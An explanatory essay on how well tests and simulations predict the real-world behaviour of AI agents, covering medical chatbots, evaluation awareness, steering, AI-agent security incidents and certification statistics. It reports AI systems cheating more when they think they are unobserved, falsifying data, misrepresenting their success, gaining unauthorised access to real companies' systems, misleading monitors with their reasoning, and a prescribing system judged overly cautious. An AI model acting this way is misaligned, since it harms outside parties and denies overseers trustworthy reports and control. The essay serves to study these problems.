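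The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them.

Much of the loss happened in the conversation. Participants left out important symptoms and did not always take up the chatbot's correct suggestions. A better score on medical exams would do little about either problem. Because the two losses multiply, if a chatbot gets enough information to name the right condition 70% of the time, and users then pick that condition out of the reply half the time, only 35% of users end up with the right answer.

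Having another AI model play the patient is much cheaper than recruiting 1,298 people, but it may not catch this problem. When Bean and colleagues tried it, the simulated users' results predicted the real participants' results poorly. An AI model tends to describe a headache well, whereas a real person may mention the pain, forget the stiff neck and ask whether to take a paracetamol.

The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or might panic. The chatbots were also much weaker than today's. Newer ones may ask better questions, but their scores on written cases don't show whether they do.

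In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO did much better than general physicians on simulated cases. Both worked through the cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference works. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

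This is a better test than a multiple-choice exam because the system has to decide what to ask. It is strong evidence that AI can reason through a case better than most doctors can when both get the same information in the same way. But in a simulated case, the system gets an answer to the question it asks. The patients the chatbots failed in the British study were hard to help because they didn't know what was worth mentioning. The physicians were also working in an unusual format, and doctors in the Chinese study with actors scored differently on a screen than in their clinics.

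So far, most evidence from real clinics is about doctors who use AI, not AI that works alone. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool that warned them about possible mistakes, across 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Reviewers found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Their patients did not report significantly better recoveries.

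The Nairobi study is evidence that the tool helps, but it doesn't show whether a test score predicts how much it helps. To find that out, researchers would have to put several AI systems with different scores into similar clinics. The clinicians in Nairobi also made the final decisions, so the study can't show how well the AI would have done if it had made them itself.

### Judging which work is worth doing

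The tests so far give the agent a task. A professional also has to decide which tasks are worth doing and whether the results mean anything, and AI scores on these judgments are much less impressive.

One of Epoch's tasks was to run a small trial experiment on AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs never reached an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The agent had misread the situation, much as surgeons do when they cut the wrong duct with good technique. An automatic check of the code would have missed the error, because the code ran and the numbers were correct.

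TASTE, which Baig, Joren and Benton introduced in August 2026, tests this kind of judgment more directly. It contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the model has to pick the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

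Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, which should have done better if judgment improved along with general ability. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which was near the top of Epoch's index that month, scored below chance.

The mismatch is striking, but TASTE does not measure real success either. It compares models' judgments with expert opinion, and experts disagree with one another about a quarter of the time if the human estimate is right. Nobody yet knows which proposals would have turned out well. A model could in principle score below chance because it noticed something the experts missed, but that explanation is generous and no evidence supports it.

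In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye describe asking AI agents to invent a new method for training AI models. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that the agents had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method gave. The agents could write and run the experiments, so coding ability was probably not what held them back. But the comparison is demanding because researchers publish the ideas that worked. Most human teams given the same assignment would probably fall short of the published method too.

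### Replaying real conversations

If a test predicts badly because its tasks differ from real ones, developers can build the test from their records of what people ask AI systems to do. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI researchers took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply from each, and had a newer model write its own. They could then count how often the new replies contained a given unwanted behaviour before releasing the model.

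The method revealed a problem that nobody had thought to test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and then presented the result as if it had looked something up.

Replaying real requests is the best available answer to the doubts about testing. The requests are as vague, badly spelled and oddly mixed as they are in actual use, and the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. Developers can also check the forecasts after release, which airlines cannot do for engine fires. If replays suggest that a model will mislead users in one conversation in 1,000, developers can count how often it does so after release and compare that with the forecast.

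The size of the error depends heavily on how rare the behaviour is. If a developer replays 100,000 conversations and finds ten cases, the estimated rate is one in 10,000, but by chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from about half that to nearly twice it. If the developer finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as three in 100,000. At that rate, a service with hundreds of millions of conversations a day would have thousands of cases daily.

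Replays also stop at the new model's next reply. They include the user's first, incomplete description of a headache, which simulated users get wrong, but not how the user would have answered the new model's follow-up question. This hardly matters in a one-line exchange, but it could have mattered a great deal in the British study, where users also went wrong after the chatbot had answered.

Real work is harder to predict for agents because their actions change what happens next. A developer testing a new model can replay the first 20 steps of a job in which the old model searched a company's files and edited a program. But if the new model deletes a file at step 21, the record doesn't show what would have followed. To find out, the developer needs a working copy of the company's systems, and the accuracy of the forecast depends on how closely that copy matches the real ones.

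## AI agents that can tell a test from real use

Even a test built from real conversations may contain clues that it is a test. Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model can recognise a test without saying so, and it can recognise a test and say so without behaving differently. Only a change in behaviour directly makes the test a worse predictor of real use. If an agent works out that a company's files are fake but handles them as it would real ones, the result still holds.

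### Recognising a test and saying so

Researchers measure whether a model can tell tests from real use by showing it records of AI systems at work in both and asking which are which. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 records from 61 sources. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), the scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents.

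The figures depend on the method. *EvalDetectBench* reports that a question that works well for one model may not work well for another, and that scores change with the model that produced the records. When a model seems to recognize a test, it may therefore sometimes be recognizing another model's style.

Other researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect whether a prompt came from a test, using the numbers (activations) that the model computes as it reads. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes scored above 0.7 for all six models. But this shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model behaves differently because of it. A probe could probably also tell French prompts from German ones, even if the model behaved equally well in both languages.

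Larger models seem to be better at recognizing tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in open-weights models. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

To find out how often models say that they are in a test, researchers search the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gives rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has newer figures, some of them from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception:

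| Setting | GPT-6 Astra | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% | not given |

The rate was only 0.76% in the original records of the staff's coding tasks, which came from several models. All these rates probably understate recognition, because models don't write down everything that affects their answers. A rate could also fall because a model has stopped mentioning tests that it still recognises.

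### Behaving differently in a test

The simplest way to measure a change in behaviour is to give a model the same task with and without a sentence saying that the task is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports this comparison for a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, and in 34% of runs without that sentence. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 53% of runs with the sentence and 57% without it.

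This work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, although it had cheated very little on most of the tasks designed to catch cheating. It may therefore have done well on those tasks partly because it recognized them as tests, and not only because it was honest.

A test of ability can also become unreliable when the agent recognises it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and got hold of the test's answers. A correct answer obtained this way is weak evidence of how well the model does research.

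Developers also try to judge the effect from the model's reasoning or activations. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task, and "oversight gaming" to mean acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Another AI model reads the written reasoning to decide which cases qualify, and OpenAI acknowledges that this cannot establish what caused the behaviour.

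Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 are similarly hard to use. Its reviewers, using tools that read the model's internal state, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three recent models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The objection is fair, since the 43% could include both more careful and less careful choices than usual.

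In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests, although one might expect them to do better. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed success rates substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

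A wrong guess about the purpose of a test could easily have this effect. For example, an agent updating a database might get a warning that it lacks permission. It may look for a way around the warning if it thinks the test measures persistence, but it will stop if it thinks the test measures caution. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose, which supports this explanation. However, the real situations may also have been easier in ways the researchers could not match.

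### Why a pilot's check still works

A test can be useful even if the test-taker recognises it as a test. Pilots always know when they are in a simulator, but simulator checks are still of some use, because knowing that an engine failure is fake does not give a pilot the skill to land on one engine. The Canadian emergency-medicine residents knew that their simulated patients were not real, but their simulator ratings still correlated with their ratings on real patients.

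The pilots in Landman and colleagues' stall experiment knew throughout that they were in a simulator, but they still did much worse when the stall surprised them than when they expected it. Hsu and Arnesen similarly found that knowing there was a test mattered much less than knowing what it was about.

Recognizing a test distorts its result more when the test measures what someone chooses to do rather than what they can do, because caution has no drawbacks in a simulator. Most safety tests of AI agents measure choices, because developers already know that the agent can, for example, delete files and want to find out whether it will.

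A simple model gives a rough idea of the possible error. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of test runs and behaves perfectly in those, and in the rest it behaves as it would in real use. Then

rate in real use = rate in the test / (1 − a)

The true rate of bad behaviour is twice the observed rate if the model recognises half of the runs as tests, and 20 times the observed rate if it recognises 95% of them.

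In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra recognised 50.6% of the runs as tests and falsified nothing in those, its rate in real use would still be only about 0.34%. For that rate to match Sol's 36%, Astra would need to have recognised about 99.5% of the runs. This is possible because the runs share one set-up, so a clue that reveals one as a test may reveal nearly all of them. Apollo was therefore right to conclude that, with so much test awareness and only three days of testing, low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

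### Changing the model's internal representation of a test

Researchers can't make a pilot forget that the simulator is a simulator, but they can attempt something similar with an AI model. They look for a direction in the activations that distinguishes tests from real use, then push the activations along it while the model works:

new activations = old activations + λv

Here v is the direction and λ is the strength of the push. Pushing the other way, or removing the direction altogether, is meant to suppress the model's representation of being in a test. This is called steering, and *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) is an early example.

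The results differ between models. Hobbhahn reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied steering to a version of Llama 3.3, an open model. Increasing awareness cut the model's self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%, but suppressing awareness left the score almost unchanged. The simplest explanation is that there was little awareness to suppress, since only 0.8% of the model's responses had mentioned testing beforehand.

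Steering is an experiment, so unlike reading a model's reasoning, it can show that changing an internal signal changes how a particular model behaves in a particular test. It is harder to show that the signal represents only a belief about being tested. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), pushing a model towards sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised its evaluation awareness about as much as pushing it towards scheming. The signals seem to overlap, so suppressing awareness may also make the model less eager to please.

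Steering can also damage the model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that steering with directions taken from one narrow task could cause bad behaviour in unrelated areas, and that strong steering made the output incoherent. If a model behaves worse after researchers suppress its awareness of being tested, they may have revealed its ordinary behaviour or damaged it. Steering equally strongly in a random direction would help them tell which happened.

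Telling a model that it is not being tested may work better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that signals evaluation awareness with a marker in its output. This statement almost eliminated the marker, and steering was less effective. Telling the model that it was in real use had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test a model that is already in use.

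Even if suppression completely stopped the model from representing the tasks as a test, the results would show only how it behaves on those tasks. If the tasks are unlike real work, the results can still mispredict how the model will behave on the job.

### Treating real systems as a simulation

Mistaking real use for a test can be more dangerous than the reverse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to real companies or other outsiders. The models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a made-up target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

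In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of the simulation. The company later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site. Researchers later showed each piece of output from the incident separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. An internal research model showed a smaller gap, 66% compared with 31%, while it was trying to work out whether the internet it had reached was real. Both models could recognise evidence that the systems were real, but they discounted much of it while pursuing the task.

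The researchers replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. When the researchers added an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet, the model never continued by the same route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

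Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was knowingly dishonest, though Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal state showed weak signs of unspoken doubt.

Believing that nothing is real can make an agent behave worse because its actions seem harmless. Suppose an action would do 100 times as much harm in a real system as finishing the task would do good. An agent weighing the two should go ahead only if it is more than 99% sure that the system is fake. At one point, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When a researcher asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to between 1% and 2%, which is still above the 1% limit in this example.

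Training may encourage models to mistake real use for a simulation. Many of Claude's training tasks are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it believes one probable contributor was leaving out some training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. A version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

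A belief that the environment was simulated doesn't explain all four incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated. It repeatedly tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work.

Researchers cannot easily tell whether newer models have improved. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly saying that the environment was fake. A simulation cannot show whether such an agent is careless only when nothing is real or would also dismiss real evidence.

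The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also could not tell how far GPT-6 Astra's suspicion that its environment was simulated had influenced its behaviour. In AISI's simulated exercises, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, but in only two of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

A model that thinks it is in a test may believe that someone is watching, which is a reason to behave well, or that nothing real is at stake, which is an excuse to be careless. It may also believe both. This may be why evaluation awareness improves behaviour in some experiments and worsens it in others. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that real behaviour is worse.

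### Possible remedies

Making tests more realistic may only partly solve this problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates clues in the environment, which developers can often fix, from clues in the task itself, which may be unavoidable. For example, an agent in sole charge of a power station's safety systems might reasonably suspect a test, because nobody is likely to have given an AI agent that job. More realistic simulations could also backfire in training, because a model that has seen many of them may be quicker to mistake real use for a test.

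*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* recommends that developers replay tasks from real use. For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using another model to simulate the tools' responses. An AI judge shown each original alongside its replay mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in these replays, 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, the reduction was 57%, so stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain the improvement. Replays contain only situations that have already come up, so they are a good test of ordinary work but a poor test of the rare emergencies that worry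 people most.

Monitoring after release avoids most of the problem, because it records the behaviour that testers wanted to predict. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. But the harm may be done before monitoring detects it, and detection may be slow. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company discovered it only in August, after its first search had missed it.

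A model's reasoning can also mislead monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When it reviewed the actions without that reasoning, it flagged about half. Anthropic says that its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, catch this behaviour reliably. These monitors partly address the complaint that monitoring comes too late.

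Other proposals are less developed. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests removing information about particular tests from training data, but says the case so far rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, propose making real use look more like a test, so that a badly behaved model can never be sure it is safe to misbehave. This might restrain a model that behaves better when it thinks it may be watched, but the Anthropic incidents are a strong reason not to try it on a model that becomes careless when it thinks its situation isn't real.

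Recognising a test directly damages prediction only if it changes the model's behaviour, so developers could also accept that models will recognise tests and train them to behave the same way regardless. Anthropic already asks this of Claude in its published principles, advising it "to behave as if the consequences may be real". Testers can check for consistency by running each task with and without a sentence saying that it is a test. But a model that recognises the test without being told will treat both versions as tests, and may look consistent even if it would behave differently in real use.

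## The argument from a simulator pass to real authority

A model that behaves better in tests than in real use breaks one step in a longer argument, which leads from a good performance in a simulator to permission to act in the real world. That argument rests on the four inferences that Cook and Hatala take from Michael Kane:

1. Scoring: the score reflects what the candidate did in the test.
2. Generalisation: the candidate would have scored about the same on other scenarios of the same kind.
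3. Extrapolation: performance in the simulator carries over to real work.
4. Decision: that performance is good enough for the authority the candidate would receive.

All four inferences have to hold, so strong evidence for one can't make up for missing evidence for another. If an examiner is 90% sure of the scoring inference, and 90% sure of each later inference provided the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

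### How the inferences hold up

Scoring is fairly reliable for people, although raters agree less on whether someone performed at a professional's level than on checklist items. It is a bigger problem for coding agents, because automatic tests pass many patches that maintainers would reject.

The main weakness of tests of judgment is poor generalisation, because people who do well in one scenario often do badly in the next. Benchmarks with few tasks have the same weakness, but AI developers can add scenarios far more cheaply than a medical board can.

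The evidence that simulator results extrapolate to real work is mixed for surgeons, whose scores predict their performance in the operating room better than their patients' outcomes. There is little such evidence for pilots, and what they do in announced drills may not carry over to surprise emergencies. AI agents may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in real work.

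Of Kane's inferences, researchers have least studied the one from a test result to a decision about the trainee. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool*, a 2026 paper on setting up a surgical robot, sorts its evidence by these inferences and concludes that the test is good enough for giving trainees feedback but not yet for accrediting them.

Cook and Hatala show that whether the evidence for a test is good enough depends on what a pass allows. They imagine a checklist for lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from around the spinal cord with a needle. They judge the evidence good enough to let a first-year resident who passes try the procedure on a patient under supervision, but inadequate for certifying neurologists to do it alone, partly because nobody had directly compared simulator scores with performance on patients.

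### False passes and false failures

Suppose 10,000 candidates take a check, and 100 of them are unfit, meaning they would mishandle a real emergency. A good version of the check fails 80% of the unfit candidates. A weak version, perhaps one in which the examiner announces every emergency, fails only 20% of them. Both versions fail 5% of the 9,900 fit candidates.

| | Good check | Weak check |
|---|---|---|
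| Fit candidates who pass | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Unfit candidates who pass | 20 | 80 |
| Fit candidates who fail | 495 | 495 |
| Unfit candidates who fail | 80 | 20 |
| Unfit share of those who pass | 0.21% | 0.84% |
| Unfit share of those who fail | 14% | 4% |

Before the check, each candidate had a 1% chance of being unfit. Passing the good check cuts that chance almost fivefold, while passing the weak check barely changes it. But more than 99% of those who pass either version are fit, so an airline could not tell which version it had just from how well its certified pilots were doing.

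Failures are even easier to misread. In the good check, 86% of those who fail would have handled the emergency. Fit candidates outnumber unfit ones by 99 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the failures. A failure is therefore a good reason to test or train someone again, but not to end their career.

But retakes also let more unfit candidates pass. If everyone who failed the good check took it again with the same odds, 470 of the 495 fit candidates who had failed would pass, along with 16 of the 80 unfit ones. The unfit share among certificate holders would rise from 0.21% to 0.36%. The real increase would probably be smaller, since someone who lacks a skill is likely to fail again. Retraining between attempts helps if it makes people better at handling emergencies, but does harm if it only improves their performance on the check.

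The good check is also better than most real tests. If scores and performance are normally distributed and the unfit are the worst 1% of candidates, a test that fails about 6% of candidates needs a correlation of about 0.80 with real performance to catch 80% of the unfit. At the pooled surgical correlation of 0.51, a test with the same failure rate would catch about 40% of them.

### Perfect records and the rule of three

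Developers can put an agent through far more trials than any pilot or surgeon will ever face, and the agent may not fail any of them. The chance that a candidate with a failure rate of p gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an agent that completes 300 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, because an agent with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, a 1% failure rate means about ten bad acts a day. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. Ruling out more than one bad act a day with the same confidence would take 3,000 trials without a failure.

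Nobody certifies people by testing them on 300 simulated emergencies. At 20 minutes each, the tests would take 100 hours, and a pilot who practised an engine failure twice a year would need 150 years to finish. Examiners rely instead on what they know about people. A pilot who has landed well on one engine three times has probably learned something general and will manage the fourth landing too. The same assumption is riskier for AI agents, because some have handled difficult work and then delivered an empty folder.

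The rule also requires the trials to be independent. Suppose the 300 trials are really ten scenarios, each run 30 times. If the agent does the same thing every time it meets a scenario, the developer has only ten separate results, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%. For cases in between, a rough formula gives the number of independent trials that the runs are worth:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

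Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results in the same scenario. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, 300 runs give about as much information as 19 independent trials, and the failure rate could be around 15%.

The trials must also be representative of real work. If the test leaves out 2% of an agent's real tasks, and the agent gets all of those wrong, it will make about 20 mistakes in 1,000 tasks, however many trials it has passed. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a supervised diagnostic system on 60 constructed scenarios and acknowledges that they do not represent real clinical practice. Even if they did, 60 cases without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of about 5%.

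Because trials are cheap, a developer whose agent fails may also be tempted to adjust it slightly and run the test again. Even if the adjustments leave the true failure rate at 1%, the agent has about an even chance of passing all 300 trials at least once in 14 attempts. A certifying body should therefore ask how many times the developer has run the test, or keep the scenarios secret.

### Full authority straight after a pass

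The best argument for giving full authority to everyone who passes is that waiting also hurts people. In 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions under a special agreement with the state. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*, the company's founders argued that "the status quo is the biggest risk", because 125,000 people a year die after not taking their medication as prescribed. One founder attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription.

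An invented example shows when this argument works. Suppose 10,000 patients need a renewal. Going without one harms 2% of patients, the AI system working alone harms 0.5%, and a doctor who checks its decisions prevents all of that harm. If the system works alone, 50 patients come to harm. If doctors must check every renewal and have time for only 1,000 patients, the other 9,000 go without and 180 come to harm, so giving the system full authority is much better. If the doctors have time for 9,000, only 20 come to harm and checking is better. The two policies harm the same number of patients when doctors can check 7,500.

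The founders' figures don't show which situation Utah is in. The 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine, and Doctronic's patients were already getting renewals while a doctor checked each one. The harm from delay was therefore a good reason to start the service, but it is a reason to remove the doctor only if doctors can't keep up.

Full authority also makes sense when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, or when involving a human makes the work worse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) suggests that involving a human could do this if the information is too complex for the user to understand.

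### Entry to supervised work

A pass can instead admit the candidate to real work under supervision. The simulator test then has to show only that the candidate is good enough to start, which takes much less evidence. Suppose a supervisor prevents nine in ten of the bad outcomes that unfit people would cause. The harm remaining after the weak check is then the same as an unfit share of 0.08% would cause without supervision. The good check alone leaves an unfit share of 0.21%, so the weak check with good supervision is safer.

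Supervised work also produces a record of how the candidate does the actual job, which simulators can't. Utah's AI pilot programs use this approach, loosening supervision in stages. The terms below come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

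| Company | What the AI may do | Doctors check before issue | Doctors check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% each month |
| Legion | Renew some psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then monthly samples |
| Nolla | Start and renew acne treatments applied to the skin | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients, then weekly samples |

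By the rule of three, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2% after 250 cases without one, or 3% after 100. Legion's target is for doctors to agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests. The system can therefore proceed with four disagreements, in which case the true disagreement rate could be as high as 3.6%. Many disagreements are harmless, but a few hundred cases can't rule out a rare dangerous error.

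Doctronic's early results also show how much the method of counting agreement matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in its first five months. In the other cases they asked for more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases. Neither figure would meet Legion's target. The second doctors saw only cases that the first had questioned, so their reviews could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer procedure would also send them some cases that the first doctor had approved.

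About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in an update that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits either. It also said that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system.

Supervision is expensive. If a reviewer needs one minute per action, an agent taking 1,000 actions a day requires almost 17 hours of reviewing, or more than two full-time jobs. Reviewers may also stop paying attention. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, point out that a low rate of corrections can mean either a competent agent or a careless reviewer, and recommend planting errors from time to time to find out which. The results allow a simple correction:

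true error rate = share of outputs corrected / share of planted errors caught

If reviewers correct 1% of an agent's outputs but catch only 60% of the errors planted to test them, the agent's true error rate is about 1.7%, assuming the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

A supervisor also has to be able to step in before the harm is done. A captain can take the controls from a co-pilot, but a surgeon can cut a bile duct too quickly for a supervisor to stop it. Agents are easier to supervise in this respect because most of their actions can wait for approval. Utah gives up that advantage in the later stages, when a patient may already have taken the drug by the time a doctor reviews the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in its second phase, although the draft agreement requires it to review all of them. If Doctronic checked 100 patients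 instead of 1,000 and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, rather than 0.3%.

Rare emergencies may never come up while the supervisor is watching, so simulators are still the best place to test for them.

### Authority limited to tested situations

The certifying body can also let the candidate work alone, but only in the kinds of situation that the test covered. This avoids much of the doubt about whether the test result generalises, and saves the cost of constant supervision. Airlines similarly keep new co-pilots from landing in strong crosswinds.

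Some limits are easier to enforce on software than on people. Nolla's system can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. Disagreement on one recommendation in 25 would be alarming for heart drugs but is easier to accept for a skin cream.

Working within limits still requires judgment, because somebody has to notice when a case falls outside them. Legion's system must pass patients to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. It can detect these only if the patient mentions them or it asks the right question, and participants in the British chatbot study often left out important symptoms. A situation can also change after work has begun, as when an airline sends a new pilot out in calm weather and the wind rises before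 the landing.

An agent that hands over too many cases is safe but not very useful. Doctors called Doctronic's system "overly cautious" in 31% of the clinical cases it declined to renew, and one of the founders said the company could tune it to approve more. Doing so may well be right, but it would weaken the earlier evidence, because doctors would have checked a more cautious version than the one patients would get.

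### Errors shared by every copy

When an examiner uses the good check to certify 9,425 pilots, about 20 of them will be unfit. They will be scattered among different crews, and most will fly with a fit colleague. If a company deploys 9,425 copies of one AI model, however, the copies are either all fit or all unfit. If the model has a 0.21% chance of being unfit, the expected number of unfit copies is still about 20, but the actual number will be either zero, which is very likely, or 9,425. In the second case, all the copies would mishandle the same situation, possibly on the same day.

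Copies of the same model make poor safeguards for one another because they share the same tendencies, even though their output varies from run to run and depends on the task. A second pilot can catch many of the first pilot's errors, but a second copy of a model may miss most of the first copy's errors. A person or a different model is therefore a better reviewer.

Certifying software agents also has advantages over certifying people. A developer who finds a fault can correct it in every copy at once, whereas an airline has to retrain its pilots one by one. A certifying body can also be much stricter with software, because failing a fit agent ruins nobody's career. Suppose 1% of the agents that developers submit are unfit, and a very strict test fails 99% of those and half of the fit ones. Only about 0.02% of the agents that pass will be unfit. Testing surgeons this strictly would soon cause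 a shortage, but for agents the main drawback is a delay in getting useful ones to work.

Shared errors also strengthen the case for starting small. Utah's limits of 100 or 250 patients are too low to reveal a rare fault, but they keep a common one from reaching thousands of people before a doctor notices it.

### Licences and certificates for AI agents

Several recent proposals would turn these ideas into general rules. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what an organisation allows it to do, and defines five levels of permission. The paper predicts that most real applications will stay at the lowest three, in which people start each task or supervise the agent as it works. For medicine, *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) recommends asking what evidence is sufficient for the next level of action, rather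 than whether the system is intelligent enough. That is a better question, but answering it still requires numbers such as those above.

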